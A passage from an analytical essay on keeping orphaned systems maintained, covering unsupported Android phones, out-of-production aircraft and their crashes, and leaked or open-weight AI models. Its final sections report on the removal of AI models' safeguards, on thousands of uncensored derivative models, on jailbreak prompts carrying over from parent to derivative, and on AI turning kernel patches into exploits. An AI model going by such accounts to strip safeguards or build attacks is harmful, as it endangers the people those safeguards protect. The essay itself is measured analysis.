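The frozen layer accounts for a small part of the published flaws, but its share of the danger is uncertain. For the Galaxy Z Fold3, Acar and colleagues matched 426 flaws through the Android version and only 11 through the chip, before removing those that Samsung had already repaired. In principle, volunteers could repair nearly all of the first group. But people find more flaws in code they can read, and the 289 bugs that Wen and colleagues found in one project suggest that the published list for blobs is far from complete. The frozen layer's share of the danger probably grows as the phone ages and volunteers fix everything else.

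### Kernel fixes that arrive late on supported phones

The kernel lies between these cases. Anyone may repair it, but a fix has to go from Linux developers to Google, which copies it into its own Android kernels, and then to the phone maker, which includes the new kernel in an update.

Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, timed this for 17 flaws that they had shown to be exploitable on Android:

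- Fixes reached Google's monthly kernel releases after a median of 21.5 days, counting only the releases that eventually got them. When they included releases that were still unrepaired, the median was at least 71 days.
- Fixes reached Google's own Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 after a median of 181 days. This figure rests on eight cases, each of which is one flaw on one phone model.
- In another nine cases the phone still had no fix when the study ended, and half of these had been waiting for at least 154 days.
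- About 64% of the Pixel software releases they examined contained at least one of the 17 flaws after its details were already public.

These are new phones with full support from Google, which develops Android. In four of the eight repaired cases, the phone got the fix only because Google moved it to a different kernel release, and the previous release stayed unrepaired. In July 2026 Google published a kernel release that fixed one of the flaws, but the Pixel 10 still didn't have it 76 days later, after three software updates.

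Acar and colleagues, by contrast, found that Pixels got their monthly updates without delay. Both findings can be right because they measure delay from different starting points. Acar and colleagues counted from Google's bulletin, but only three of the 17 kernel flaws ever appeared in one, so a phone with every patch in the bulletins can still have a publicly known kernel flaw.

The delay matters more than it used to. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the fault was, and Shehada and Qian found that AI models can now turn some of these fixes into working attacks within hours.

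Volunteers might do better than phone makers here, since they can take fixes straight from the public kernel code without waiting for a phone update. This is harder for an old phone, because Linux's developers maintain each kernel series for only a limited number of years, and after that volunteers have to adapt every fix themselves. They may also not know that a flaw affects their phone if it isn't in the bulletins.

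### A Pixel 3 five years after support ended

Google released the Pixel 3 in October 2018 and promised three years of updates, so by October 2026 the phone was about five years past its promised support. LineageOS lists it under version 22.2, which is based on Android 15. The phone's layers are in very different states:

| Layer | Who can repair it | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Android system | Volunteers, using Google's published fixes | Kept up with the monthly bulletins, two Android versions behind the newest |
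| Linux kernel | Volunteers, who have the source code | Version 4.9, which Linux's developers stopped maintaining in January 2023 |
| Blobs for graphics, camera and other parts | Google and its suppliers | Frozen at about the end of Google's support |
| Firmware for the modem and bootloader | Google and its suppliers | Frozen at about the end of Google's support |
| Check of the system at start-up | Nobody, while the bootloader is unlocked | Off |

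The phone's settings display a date called the *security patch level*, a piece of text that whoever builds the system sets to match one of Google's bulletins. According to FSFE, LineageOS raises the date only when developers have merged all of a month's fixes, so on an official build it is a fairly accurate description of the Android system. The build may also include some later fixes.

But the date covers less than most owners probably assume. Google's monthly bulletins have two patch levels. A date ending in 01 covers flaws in the Android system, and one ending in 05 also covers flaws in the kernel, the chips and the makers' closed components. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the 01 level on phones they still supported, while Google used the 05 level.

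A second date, the *vendor security patch level*, covers the blobs and other parts from the maker. FSFE explains that LineageOS cannot move this date forward once the maker stops releasing updates. A Pixel 3 can therefore correctly show a date from this autumn for Android and one from about five years ago for the maker's parts. An owner who looks only at the first date will think the phone is safer than it is.

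Neither date shows that anyone has tested the phone for the flaws in question. The dates also don't cover kernel flaws that never appeared in a bulletin. A recent monthly date has meant less since September 2025, when Google moved most fixes to the quarterly releases.

Of the three tests, this Pixel 3 passes the first, because it works. It passes the repair test for the Android system, which gets fixes about as quickly as on many supported phones, but fails it for the blobs and firmware, which never get fixes. The harm test is unresolved, since counts of unrepaired flaws don't show how often attackers use them against the few thousand people who run LineageOS on a given old phone.

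### Why GrapheneOS drops phones that LineageOS keeps

GrapheneOS is another community version of Android, designed for security on Google's Pixels. It fully supports a phone only while the maker still supplies security updates for the firmware and drivers. After that, it has sometimes continued with limited releases to protect owners who have not yet replaced the phone, but it treats the phone as insecure and advises them to replace it. GrapheneOS also lets owners lock the bootloader again with the project's own key, which LineageOS does not support.

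The developers of GrapheneOS have the skills to support the Pixel 3, as LineageOS does. They choose not to because they think a system can't be secure if the layers beneath it have known vulnerabilities that nobody can fix. This is a form of the orphan-failure claim, made by people who maintain Android but didn't create it.

Owners who can afford a new phone, or who have reason to fear a skilled attacker, are better off following GrapheneOS's advice. Those who would otherwise keep using the Pixel 3 with Google's last software gain several years of updates from LineageOS, including fixes for most of the published flaws. LineageOS is more useful to owners of phones without vendor updates, but it also makes it easier to keep a phone that should perhaps be retired.

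### Google's source releases since 2025

Google now publishes less of the code that community Android depends on, and publishes it later.

Pixels used to be the easiest phones for volunteers to support because Google released their device trees, driver files and full history of kernel changes. Google stopped releasing these with Android 16 in 2025. According to heise online, LineageOS developers expected that Pixels would probably remain well supported, thanks to work by CalyxOS, another community version of Android, but Pixels no longer get new LineageOS versions first. Android Central described Pixels as on an equal footing with the other phones LineageOS supports. When Google drops newer Pixels, it may therefore be harder to find maintainers for them than it was for older ones.

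Google also publishes Android's source code later than it used to. It released the first quarterly update of Android 16 for Pixels in September 2025 but did not publish the code until November. Previously, the code appeared at the same time or a few days later, according to heise online's *LineageOS 23.2 brings Material 3 Expressive and new release rhythm*. Google then moved to publishing new Android code only twice a year. Inhishonor wrote that this did not significantly change how LineageOS developers work, and the project adopted the same six-month schedule.

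None of this has stopped LineageOS, but it shows how weak the volunteers' position is. Google owes them nothing and could harm them without meaning to. If it published code only once a year, or kept more of the system closed, the volunteers could not make up the difference, because only a few of them work on security for all of Android.

### Makers that lock the bootloader

A maker can also prevent community maintenance by refusing to let owners unlock the bootloader. Volunteers may then have all the code they need but no permitted way to install it.

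In November 2025, amosbbatto argued in a widely discussed forum post, *The grim future for LineageOS and custom Android ROMs*, that this was becoming normal. He estimated that new rules at Samsung, Xiaomi, Realme and ASUS would reduce the world smartphone market share of brands on which people can install LineageOS from 42.5% to 7%. This is one enthusiast's calculation, and it treats each brand as either open or closed, although some makers have restricted unlocking without forbidding it, and rules can differ between countries and models.

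The effect on LineageOS's list will appear slowly. In July 2026 the project was still adding Samsung and Xiaomi phones that went on sale before the changes he describes, such as the Galaxy S23 and the POCO F6. Phones sold under the new rules will mostly lose their makers' support around the end of the decade or later, and their owners won't find out until then whether anybody can take over.

The same post notes that makers now have to support their phones for longer. Google promised seven years of support for the Pixel 8, more than twice what it promised for the Pixel 3. Longer support is good for most owners, who never install a community build, and it means that fewer phones in use will be without vendor updates. But owners of phones that do outlast their support will often have no community build to turn to, and only the maker can fix an unpatched phone with a locked bootloader.

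## Enthusiast operators of out-of-production aircraft

A good workshop can take a whole aircraft apart, measure a worn part and make another, but nobody may fly the aircraft without a regulator's approval. Owners of an orphaned phone, by contrast, cannot repair its binary blobs, and a locked bootloader can stop them installing the repairs they do have. Official investigators examine aircraft wreckage and publish their findings, so aviation offers better evidence on the harm test than phones or office software do.

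### How a design stays safe after production ends

A regulator approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The holder, usually the manufacturer, may build the aircraft and has duties towards those already flying. In the United States, the holder must report serious failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and supply maintenance instructions, as well as design changes that correct unsafe conditions.

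Repairing a newly found fault across a whole type usually takes five steps:

1. A mechanic or pilot finds a problem, such as a crack in a spar (one of the main beams of a wing or tail), and reports it.
2. The certificate holder's engineers work out which aircraft may have the same fault and devise an inspection or repair.
3. The holder sends owners instructions, often in a document called a service bulletin.
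4. If the fault is dangerous, the regulator issues an *airworthiness directive*, which obliges every owner of the type to do the work.
5. A licensed mechanic does the work on each aircraft and signs for it.

When a certificate holder disappears, nobody has a duty to devise repairs. Under a 2015 order to its staff, the FAA keeps the design records of a surrendered certificate and can still issue directives, but it does not take over the holder's duties.

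AOPA's *Ownership* (2012), from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association in the US, describes several ways owners fill the gap. Engines, propellers, tyres and electronics come from specialist firms rather than the aircraft's maker, and many of those firms still support them, much as Google still supports part of the software on an old phone. If hundreds or thousands of a type are still flying, other companies also find it worthwhile to get FAA approval and sell spare parts. Parts unique to the design, such as its structure, landing gear and canopy, are difficult to replace.

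US rules let owners produce replacement parts for their own aircraft, but not for sale. The owner can hire a workshop to make the part, but a mechanic has to install it and sign for it. The part has to match the original specification, including materials and any special processes, which is why original drawings are so important. Owners without them have to find a salvaged part, copy an old one or ask the FAA to approve a new one individually.

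Many owners could not get the drawings. AOPA (2006) had asked the FAA to let anyone use a type certificate whose holder could not be found. The FAA refused because the rights pass to the holder's heirs, but it confirmed that mechanics could keep maintaining aircraft without manufacturer support. Plane & Pilot's *How To Keep Older Aircraft Flying* called the result a Catch-22 because the FAA required owners to use approved data for repairs but would not release the approved data it held. H.G. Frautschy of the Vintage Aircraft Association told General Aviation News that some certificates might be "sitting in someone's attic".

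In 2012 Congress allowed the FAA to release drawings and specifications if a certificate has been inactive for three years, nobody can find the holder or an heir, and the release would improve safety. The FAA can shorten the three-year requirement to deal with an unsafe condition. Under the FAA order, staff write to the last known holder and wait 60 days, then publish a notice and wait another 180, so an owner may wait eight months even if everything goes smoothly. If the holder replies at any point, the FAA refuses the request and tells the owner to ask the holder, who may decline to help.

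### American and European rules for orphans

If a US holder surrenders a type certificate, existing aircraft keep their permission to fly. The FAA lists their serial numbers and will not certify any others, and nobody may build or import more. Surrender is final, so FAA staff have to encourage the holder to transfer the certificate to someone else instead. A later directive could still ground the whole type, and there may be nobody to design the repair that would let it fly again. Owners may also be unable to get the drawings, because the FAA keeps surrendered data for its own use unless the former holder agrees to release it.

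The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. It grants a full certificate of airworthiness only if a type certificate holder takes responsibility for ongoing oversight of the design. Types orphaned before 24 July 2018 can keep flying on a restricted certificate if EASA has issued a specification for them. According to EASA guidance last updated in January 2024, types orphaned in future may not fly at all.

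This ban would not ground most of the historic aircraft that enthusiasts fly. Under European law, national authorities regulate the airworthiness of former military aircraft and aircraft with clear historical relevance. Britain has its own system, in which ex-military aircraft operate under a permit to fly.

American officials let an orphaned aircraft type fly until somebody finds a dangerous fault, while European officials consider the lack of a responsible designer reason enough to ground it. Neither rule is evidence of how often orphaned aircraft fail, and the European rule makes this harder to find out because grounded aircraft add no accident data.

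### The Kachina and the A500

The two types that AOPA described were both orphans in practice, although somebody still owned each type certificate.

| | Varga Kachina | Adam A500 |
|---|---|---|
| Number built | 175 | Fewer than a dozen |
| Certificate holder | An individual who, according to owners, has no interest in helping them find parts | Triton Aerospace, which refused to supply drawings |
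| Drawings | Held by a former factory worker | Not available to owners |
| Owners' group | Yes | No |
| Main sources of unique parts | Owner-produced or salvaged | A second airframe |

The Kachina is a two-seater that three companies built between 1958 and 1982. Max Bishop, who had done almost every job in the Varga factory, knew how mechanics should service it and had the drawings. Any owner could take the drawings to a local workshop and have a part made. The design also uses many common parts, including some from the large manufacturers Piper and Cessna.

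Lee Beery, a mechanic who founded the owners' group, knew that the spars in the Kachina's vertical tail had problems, and he more or less wrote the directive that the FAA issued about them. He then held seminars at his house and flew to other owners to help with the repair. Volunteers thus did the certificate holder's share of the work, and the regulator made the result compulsory. Software volunteers have no one to make their repairs compulsory, so Edera could publish a repair for tokio-tar but could not make anyone install it.

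Gerard Kenney owned two of the seven A500s on the US register. Only three or four of the seven seemed to be flying. When he found cracks in an exhaust manifold, Triton would not help until the FAA persuaded it to. He found a reliable mechanic and could arrange the mechanic's training because he knew people from the original company. He could also take parts from his second aircraft, but had put this off because it would then never fly again. The A500 was still flying, but its upkeep depended on one owner's money and contacts.

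Both types were expensive to keep. Kenney paid as much for liability insurance alone as the owner of a comparable aircraft would pay for liability and damage together. Bishop knew of a Kachina owner who paid $100 for a landing-gear bushing that used to cost the factory $2. Canopies were so hard to make that some owners had scrapped their aircraft because they couldn't get one. AOPA interviewed people who were still flying, so its account probably makes orphan ownership look more workable than it is. The account also gives no accident figures, so it can't be used to judge how safe the aircraft are.

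### Vulcan XH558 and the firms behind it

The Avro Vulcan, a British Cold War nuclear bomber with four jet engines, needs more than a club with a set of drawings to keep it flying. The Vulcan to the Sky Trust, a charity, restored one, XH558, which flew again in October 2007, 14 years after leaving the Royal Air Force. It then appeared at air shows for eight seasons.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) allowed the Vulcan XH558 to fly only while firms with expert knowledge of the aircraft supported it. Those firms were Marshall Aerospace; BAE Systems, which had absorbed the Vulcan's manufacturer; and Rolls-Royce, which had absorbed the maker of its engines. In May 2015 the trust that operated XH558 announced that all three would end their support after that summer. The aircraft made its last flight in October.

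The trust gave two main reasons for XH558's retirement. The aircraft had flown at least ten per cent more hours than any other Vulcan, so engineers had no example with more hours from which to learn where it might fail next. People with the necessary expertise were also becoming harder to find. The trust said that the aircraft was still safe, and it was not retired because of an accident.

XH558, often cited as a triumph of enthusiasts, is better evidence of what volunteers can do with expert support than of what they can do alone. Enthusiasts raised the money and ran the aircraft, but it was never fully orphaned, because the successors of the original engineering firms advised on it throughout. Its retirement also partly supports the orphan-failure claim, since the firms withdrew when they could no longer predict its faults well enough. The Kachina's owners have an advantage that the trust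 lacked, because when one aircraft develops a crack, the owners of the others can check for it.

### The Ju-Air Ju 52

Ju-Air, run by an association of supporters of the Swiss Air Force, sold flights in the Junkers Ju 52, a three-engined German aircraft of the 1930s. On 4 August 2018 one of its aircraft, HB-HOT, crashed near Piz Segnas in the Alps, killing all 20 people aboard. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2370* (2021) covers the flight, the wreckage, the maintenance records and the regulator's work.

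The STSB attributed the crash to the way the pilots flew. They entered a narrow valley at low altitude, with no room to turn back, and flew dangerously slowly. Turbulence that was normal for a summer afternoon in the mountains then made them lose control, and they had no space to recover. The centre of gravity was also about a centimetre behind its rear limit, which made it easier to lose control. The pilots could not have discovered this from their calculations, because Ju-Air's planning software and its data contained errors.

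The flight was not unusual for Ju-Air. Investigators analysed radar data for 216 of its Ju 52 flights since April 2018 and found that crews had significantly broken basic rules of mountain flying in 36.6% of them. The risk was very high in 16.7% of the flights.

No manufacturer or type certificate holder had existed since Ju-Air put the aircraft into service. Ju-Air therefore wrote its own service bulletins, 41 between 1984 and 2001, and the Swiss regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation, approved them all. After that, Ju-Air stopped updating most of the bulletins and had many other parts made without a bulletin, some by companies not certified to make aircraft parts.

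The engines had a similar history. BMW, which made them, had specified a major overhaul every 200 to 300 hours. Ju-Air got the regulator to extend the interval in stages to 1,500 hours, but the engines never ran that long without needing important parts replaced. Between 2008 and the crash, engine trouble forced crews to shut down an engine or reduce its power 17 times, and they abandoned 14 of those flights.

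The wreckage had considerable corrosion and signs of fatigue fractures in a wing spar. The STSB concluded that HB-HOT was not airworthy "in either a physical or a formal sense". But the controls worked and the engines provided power until impact, and investigators found no evidence that the defects contributed to the crash.

The regulator had inspected HB-HOT's airworthiness five times since 2010 without recording a complaint. Its inspectors mostly checked formalities, lacked expertise in piston engines and trusted the mechanics they were supposed to check. The regulator had also kept the aircraft in the standard airworthiness category, although it belonged in a special category for historic aircraft. On the only passenger flight an inspector joined in ten years, the crew repeatedly flew too close to the ground, and the inspector rated the flight flawless.

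This case weakens any argument that relies on a clean accident record. The pilots did not complain about HB-HOT, and the authorities would probably not have discovered its condition if it had not crashed for another reason. The regulator withdrew the certificates of its two sister aircraft on 16 November 2018, and four days later investigators published a warning that both probably had similar defects. According to the STSB, Ju-Air then kept doing maintenance after losing its approval, and the regulator fined it.

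### The Collings Foundation B-17

The Collings Foundation, a US organisation, toured the country with a Boeing B-17, a four-engined Second World War bomber, and sold rides to the public. On 2 October 2019 the aircraft turned back soon after take-off from Bradley International Airport in Connecticut, hit the ground short of the runway and ran into vehicles and a tank of de-icing fluid. Seven people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published an *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

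The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to manage the aircraft properly after he shut down one of its right-hand engines. He lowered the landing gear too early and let the speed fall to 100 mph or less, although the aircraft would have lost the least height at about 120 mph. Investigators calculated that he could probably have reached the runway with better handling.

**Upkeep.** Poor maintenance contributed directly to the accident, as it had not in the Ju 52 crash:

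- The engine that the pilot shut down had two faulty magnetos, the devices that generate electricity for the spark plugs. One had shorted out, and the other gave weak sparks or none. A mechanic should have found the fault in the weak one at an inspection nine days earlier.
- The other right-hand engine had worn spark plugs with gaps wider than the manufacturer allowed. An inspection less than a month earlier should have caught this too. The worn plugs probably cost the aircraft more power on the same side.
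- The pilot checked the magnetos before take-off with the engines at 1,700 revolutions per minute, and they seemed normal. A B-17 ground-test checklist called for 1,900 to 2,000, which might have exposed the faults.

**Oversight.** The foundation had a safety management system, a set procedure for finding and reducing risks, but a part-time volunteer ran it, and it missed the poor maintenance. The FAA required the foundation to send its safety manual to a local office as a condition of selling rides, but nobody there reviewed it. The NTSB named both failures as contributing factors and asked the FAA to write national safety standards, including maintenance requirements, for passenger flights of this kind.

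The pilot was also the foundation's director of maintenance and looked after the B-17 on tour. He had flown about 7,300 hours in B-17s and died in the crash. His own life depended on his maintenance, so having a personal stake does not guarantee careful work. Because he held both jobs, no independent pilot or mechanic was checking him.

In another B-17 accident, in June 2011, the aircraft caught fire in flight. The NTSB attributed the fire mainly to an inadequate repair that let a fuel tank keep leaking.

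### The Shoreham Hunter

The Hawker Hunter is a British jet fighter from the 1950s. On 22 August 2015, one owned by a private company crashed on a busy road during an air show near Shoreham in southern England, killing 11 people on the ground and injuring 13 others, including the pilot. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch published its findings in *Report on the accident to Hawker Hunter T7, G-BXFI* (2017).

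The pilot entered a looping manoeuvre too slowly and used too little engine thrust on the way up, so the aircraft was too low at the top to complete it safely. The AAIB found that he then failed to abandon the manoeuvre when he should have seen that he could not finish it.

Investigators of the 2015 Hunter accident at Shoreham were worried enough about the maintenance of ex-military jets to publish a special bulletin before they had finished their investigation. According to AAIB (2015), the manufacturer of the Hunter's ejection seats recommends replacing the explosive cartridges that fire them after two years in the aircraft or six years from manufacture. *HUNT, manoeuvring, vicinity Shoreham UK, 2015*, a catalogue entry on the accident, also lists an inadequate maintenance schedule and inadequate inspection as contributors. Those are the database's classifications, and the causal factors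 that investigators gave all concern how the pilot flew the loop.

According to the AAIB, the wider context was inadequate regulatory oversight of how British air displays managed risk. Within three weeks of the crash, the CAA had announced a review of civil air displays, and investigators published their maintenance findings early partly to help with that review (AAIB, 2016).

Everyone who died at Shoreham was outside the aircraft. Unlike people who buy a ride in an old bomber, drivers on a nearby road cannot decide whether to accept the risk.

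### Accident rates without flight hours

In all three cases, investigators mainly blamed the flying, but they also criticised the maintenance and found the oversight weak. Three well-known disasters are not enough to calculate the accident rate per flight hour needed for the harm test.

There does not seem to be a reliable accident rate for historic aircraft as a group. Investigators record accidents, but operators log flight hours separately for each aircraft, and the totals for a given type are seldom public. US general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying apart from airlines and charter flights, has had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in recent years.

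Ju-Air is an example of how hard it is to judge an operator's safety without knowing how many hours its aircraft flew. The crash of HB-HOT was its first fatal accident in 36 years. To match the general aviation rate, its aircraft would have had to fly 100,000 hours in total, or nearly 2,800 a year. A few elderly aircraft probably flew far less, which suggests a worse record, but one crash is only weak evidence that Ju-Air was more dangerous than average. If its aircraft had flown 1,000 hours a year and been exactly as safe as general aviation, the expected number of fatal accidents in 36 years would have been 0.36, and the chance of at least one would have been 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%.

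The absence of fatal accidents in a small fleet is weak evidence that the type is safe. If the true rate is r fatal accidents per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So a type that has flown 10,000 hours without a fatal accident could plausibly have a rate as high as 30 per 100,000 hours, 30 times the general aviation rate. Twenty aircraft each flying 25 hours a year would take 20 years to reach 10,000 hours.

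Accident rates also don't show how many people each accident kills. A typical fatal crash of a light aircraft kills one or two people, while the Ju 52 crash killed 20. General aviation may also be the wrong comparison for flights with paying passengers. The STSB judged that Ju-Air operated at a significantly lower level of safety than the rules set for commercial air transport, the standard its passengers might reasonably have expected.

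Not every accident involving an old aircraft is an orphan failure. The NTSB's *Inadequate Planning Leads to Mid-Air Collision of Warbirds at Texas Air Show* attributes a collision between former military aircraft to poor planning, which is unrelated to the lack of a manufacturer. A fair test of orphan failure would compare orphaned and supported aircraft of similar age in similar use, and count separately the accidents to which upkeep contributed.

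### Restricted flying as a safety measure

Regulators partly make up for these uncertainties by restricting what old aircraft may do, and owners' groups accept such restrictions in principle. Before Congress opened up the design data, the Experimental Aircraft Association and the Vintage Aircraft Association proposed a new, voluntary certificate category for vintage aircraft. As Plane & Pilot described it, mechanics could fit aircraft in this category with any part that met general safety standards, without the original data or FAA approval. In exchange, the owner could never use the aircraft for hire or move it back to its old category.

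Regulators usually add restrictions after an accident. Two days after the Shoreham crash, the CAA grounded Hunters and limited vintage jets to simple flypasts in displays over land. Twelve days after the Ju 52 crash, the Swiss regulator ordered Ju-Air to carry flight loggers, fly at least 1,000 feet above uninhabited ground and 2,000 feet above inhabited ground, and keep passengers seated with belts fastened.

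Such limits can protect passengers without improving the aircraft, but only if they are enforced. European rules for commercial flights already required enough height to clear the mountains after an engine failure, which on HB-HOT's route meant more than 3,800 metres. The aircraft entered the valley at about 2,750 metres. STSB concluded that the flight could not have taken that route at that height if Ju-Air had followed the rules. But the Swiss regulator had tolerated lower flying for years.

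Flying very little also reduces the total number of accidents, even if each hour is riskier than usual, and it slows wear from use. But the aircraft still ages in a hangar, where corrosion continues and ejection-seat cartridges expire. Pilots get less practice too. The copilot of the Collings Foundation's B-17 had flown the type for 23 hours, according to the NTSB, and the rules did not require him to hold a qualification for it.

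## What communities have done with leaked and open AI models

Anyone who holds the weights of an AI model can alter them and publish the result the same day without anyone's approval, whereas the owner of an old aircraft needs a mechanic's signature before flying it with a newly made part. The altered version is a *derivative model*, and the original is its parent. People mostly alter *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights for download, but some of the best-known early work began with leaks. The evidence on upkeep comes from those leaks and from studies of Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share more than two million models.

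### Three leaks

NovelAI runs a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022, a few days after the company launched its picture generator, intruders broke into its code repositories, and people were soon sharing the model and much of the software around it. NovelAI had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so hobbyists had programs that needed only small changes to run the leaked model. They also blended its weights with those of other models, and many of the anime models they published over the following year probably contain some of NovelAI's work. By 2024 much of this activity had moved to models based on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor that Stability AI published in July 2023.

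Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted them for download on the forum 4chan. Meta got some websites to remove copies, but the weights had spread too widely to withdraw.

Outsiders improved LLaMA quickly:

- In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.
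- LLaMA could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. Researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest model further on 52,000 examples, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca.
- LLaMA could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. In June 2023 a hobbyist using the name kaiokendev found that rescaling the numbers by which the model keeps track of word order let it handle about 8,000. Researchers at Meta published the same idea that month.
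- At least two groups followed Meta's description of its training data and trained similar models from scratch, so that their versions depended neither on the leak nor on Meta's licence.

The leak was not responsible for all of this, since university researchers could get the weights by applying. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. The team behind Vicuna, another popular derivative of LLaMA, rebuilt it on Llama 2 within about a month. The original LLaMA was therefore the community's main base for less than five months. Developers still maintain llama.cpp, however, and it now runs models from many companies.

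In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called miqu to Hugging Face. A few days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and it left the copy online. Volunteers converted the copy into a form they could train and blended it with other models, often for writing fiction, though they could not recover the precision lost in compression. Within six months both Meta and Mistral had published the weights of stronger models.

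### Why the leaks are weak precedents

These cases show that outsiders can run, adapt and improve a model that its developer never meant to release. They are much weaker evidence about maintaining one for years, because in each case the community soon had something better. NovelAI's and Mistral's models were derivatives of published models, and LLaMA got an open successor in under five months. Communities therefore had an actively developed source of new models almost throughout, so these cases don't show how long they could have managed without one.

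The models were also small by today's standards. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and the leaked Mistral model had 70 billion, so a compressed copy of either could run on a powerful home computer. Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but some recent open-weight models have about a trillion weights and need a server with several specialised processors. A hobbyist with one graphics card can't easily experiment on a model that big.

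LLaMA is also a poor test of how well communities maintain safeguards, because Meta released it with little safety training to preserve. Meta and Mistral knew who was working on their models, and those people didn't have to hide. They published code and results under their usual names.

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. In 2024, RAND counted one or arguably two leading models in outsiders' hands. The lack of a confirmed theft since then is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet and the developer may not notice that a file was copied when the original is still in place.

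### What people change after uploading a model

Most published evidence about upkeep concerns open-weight models. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that upkeep on Hugging Face is mostly "perfective", meaning that people improve models that already work and seldom repair faults.

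*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) examined in more detail what the changes consist of. Most of the work went into managing data files and descriptive information, as *When Models Meet Users* reports. As a model got older, changes to its weights became rarer relative to changes to its documentation and settings.

In an ordinary program this pattern would suggest decline, as the typo corrections in Apache OpenOffice do. It is harder to interpret for a model, because developers who improve a model often publish the result under a new name, leaving no trace in the old model's history. Users who stay with the old version still get no benefit from the new one. Either way, the records show that people seldom make a long series of repairs to one set of weights, as LineageOS volunteers do for a phone.

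Even the original developers do not always keep their published copies up to date. Many publish the code for training and running a model on GitHub and the model itself on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of language models, with 904 variants. Changes on Hugging Face followed changes on GitHub by an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of the families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and it often stopped on one site while work continued on the other.

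The copy of a model on Hugging Face can fall behind its developer's version, as happened with one Indonesian language model. The copy appeared in June 2020 and did not change until late September, although the developer updated the GitHub version repeatedly in July and August. When work on the Hugging Face copy resumed, only a few of those updates reached it.

Ajibode and colleagues measured when changes happened on each site but did not trace individual repairs from one to the other. They consider their figures a lower limit on the real gap.

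### Whether repairs reach derivative models

A programmer can usually copy a repair into a fork of a program by finding the matching lines of text. A model's weights have no readable lines to match. When a developer corrects a model by training it further, the training slightly shifts a very large number of weights. Anyone who made a derivative of the old version has already shifted those weights in other directions, so the dependable way to get the correction is to repeat their own training on the new version. That requires the data and settings they used the first time, which they may not have kept.

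The work is much smaller if the derivative is only a repackaged copy. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared models' settings files on Hugging Face and found that derivatives kept 98.2% of their parents' settings on average. Much of the reuse was converting a model to a smaller format, which stores each weight in only four or eight bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Anyone can repeat the conversion on a corrected parent, but someone has to notice the correction and do it.

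Faults spread more easily than repairs among related models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites experiments in which prompts designed to trick a parent model worked better on its derivatives than prompts designed for unrelated models. A derivative inherits its parent's weaknesses because it starts from the parent's weights, but a weakness introduced in the derivative does not affect the parent. Users need to know a model's parent to tell which warnings apply to it, and the same paper tries to reconstruct family trees from the models themselves.

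The clearest figures on a known fault concern the files that hold the weights. An old but still common format allows a file to run commands on the computer that opens it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026, for this or related dangers, and searched for people still using them. They found:

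- references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in the code of at least one public project, and more than 5,000 such projects in all;
- 419 derivative models, 185 software packages and over 1,200 running applications that used flagged models;
- no sign, in any of the recurring patterns of code they identified, that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned the file before loading it.

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. People had made 24 derivatives of it, and some of these kept the dangerous format although safer formats exist.

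A scanner's flag does not prove that a file contains harmful code. Nguyen and colleagues also counted derivatives by their uploaders' labels, so they would have missed any unlabelled ones. Still, an uploader can fix this fault by saving the same weights in another format, without retraining. If such simple fixes do not spread reliably, corrections that require retraining probably spread less well. There seem to be no direct measurements of how often people rebuild a derivative on a corrected parent.

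### Derivatives with weaker safeguards

People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports for all 21 popular open-weight models in one study. Many people publish the results. Four counts give a rough idea of how many, though they measure different things:

- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words that uploaders use to advertise weaker limits and found 8,608 model repositories by 9 September 2025. The search words included "roleplay", so some of these models may have lost little.
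- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) started from a small set of known examples and followed the links between models and the data used to train them. It identified over 11,000 models without safeguards, including some that never had any.
- Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, put the number of models altered by one particular method at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024.
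- NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gave a figure of more than 5,000 for the same kind of model in September, and none in 2023.

The NPR report attributes the figure of over 6,000 to Hugging Face's own listings and credits NCITE only with the finding that models altered by this method outnumber those altered in other ways, so the figure may not have come from NCITE. NCITE's own figure, published three months later, is lower, possibly because the centre used an older count or a narrower definition. By both counts, the number rose from almost nothing to several thousand within about three years.

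The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted made up only about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download figures also include repeat downloads by the same person.

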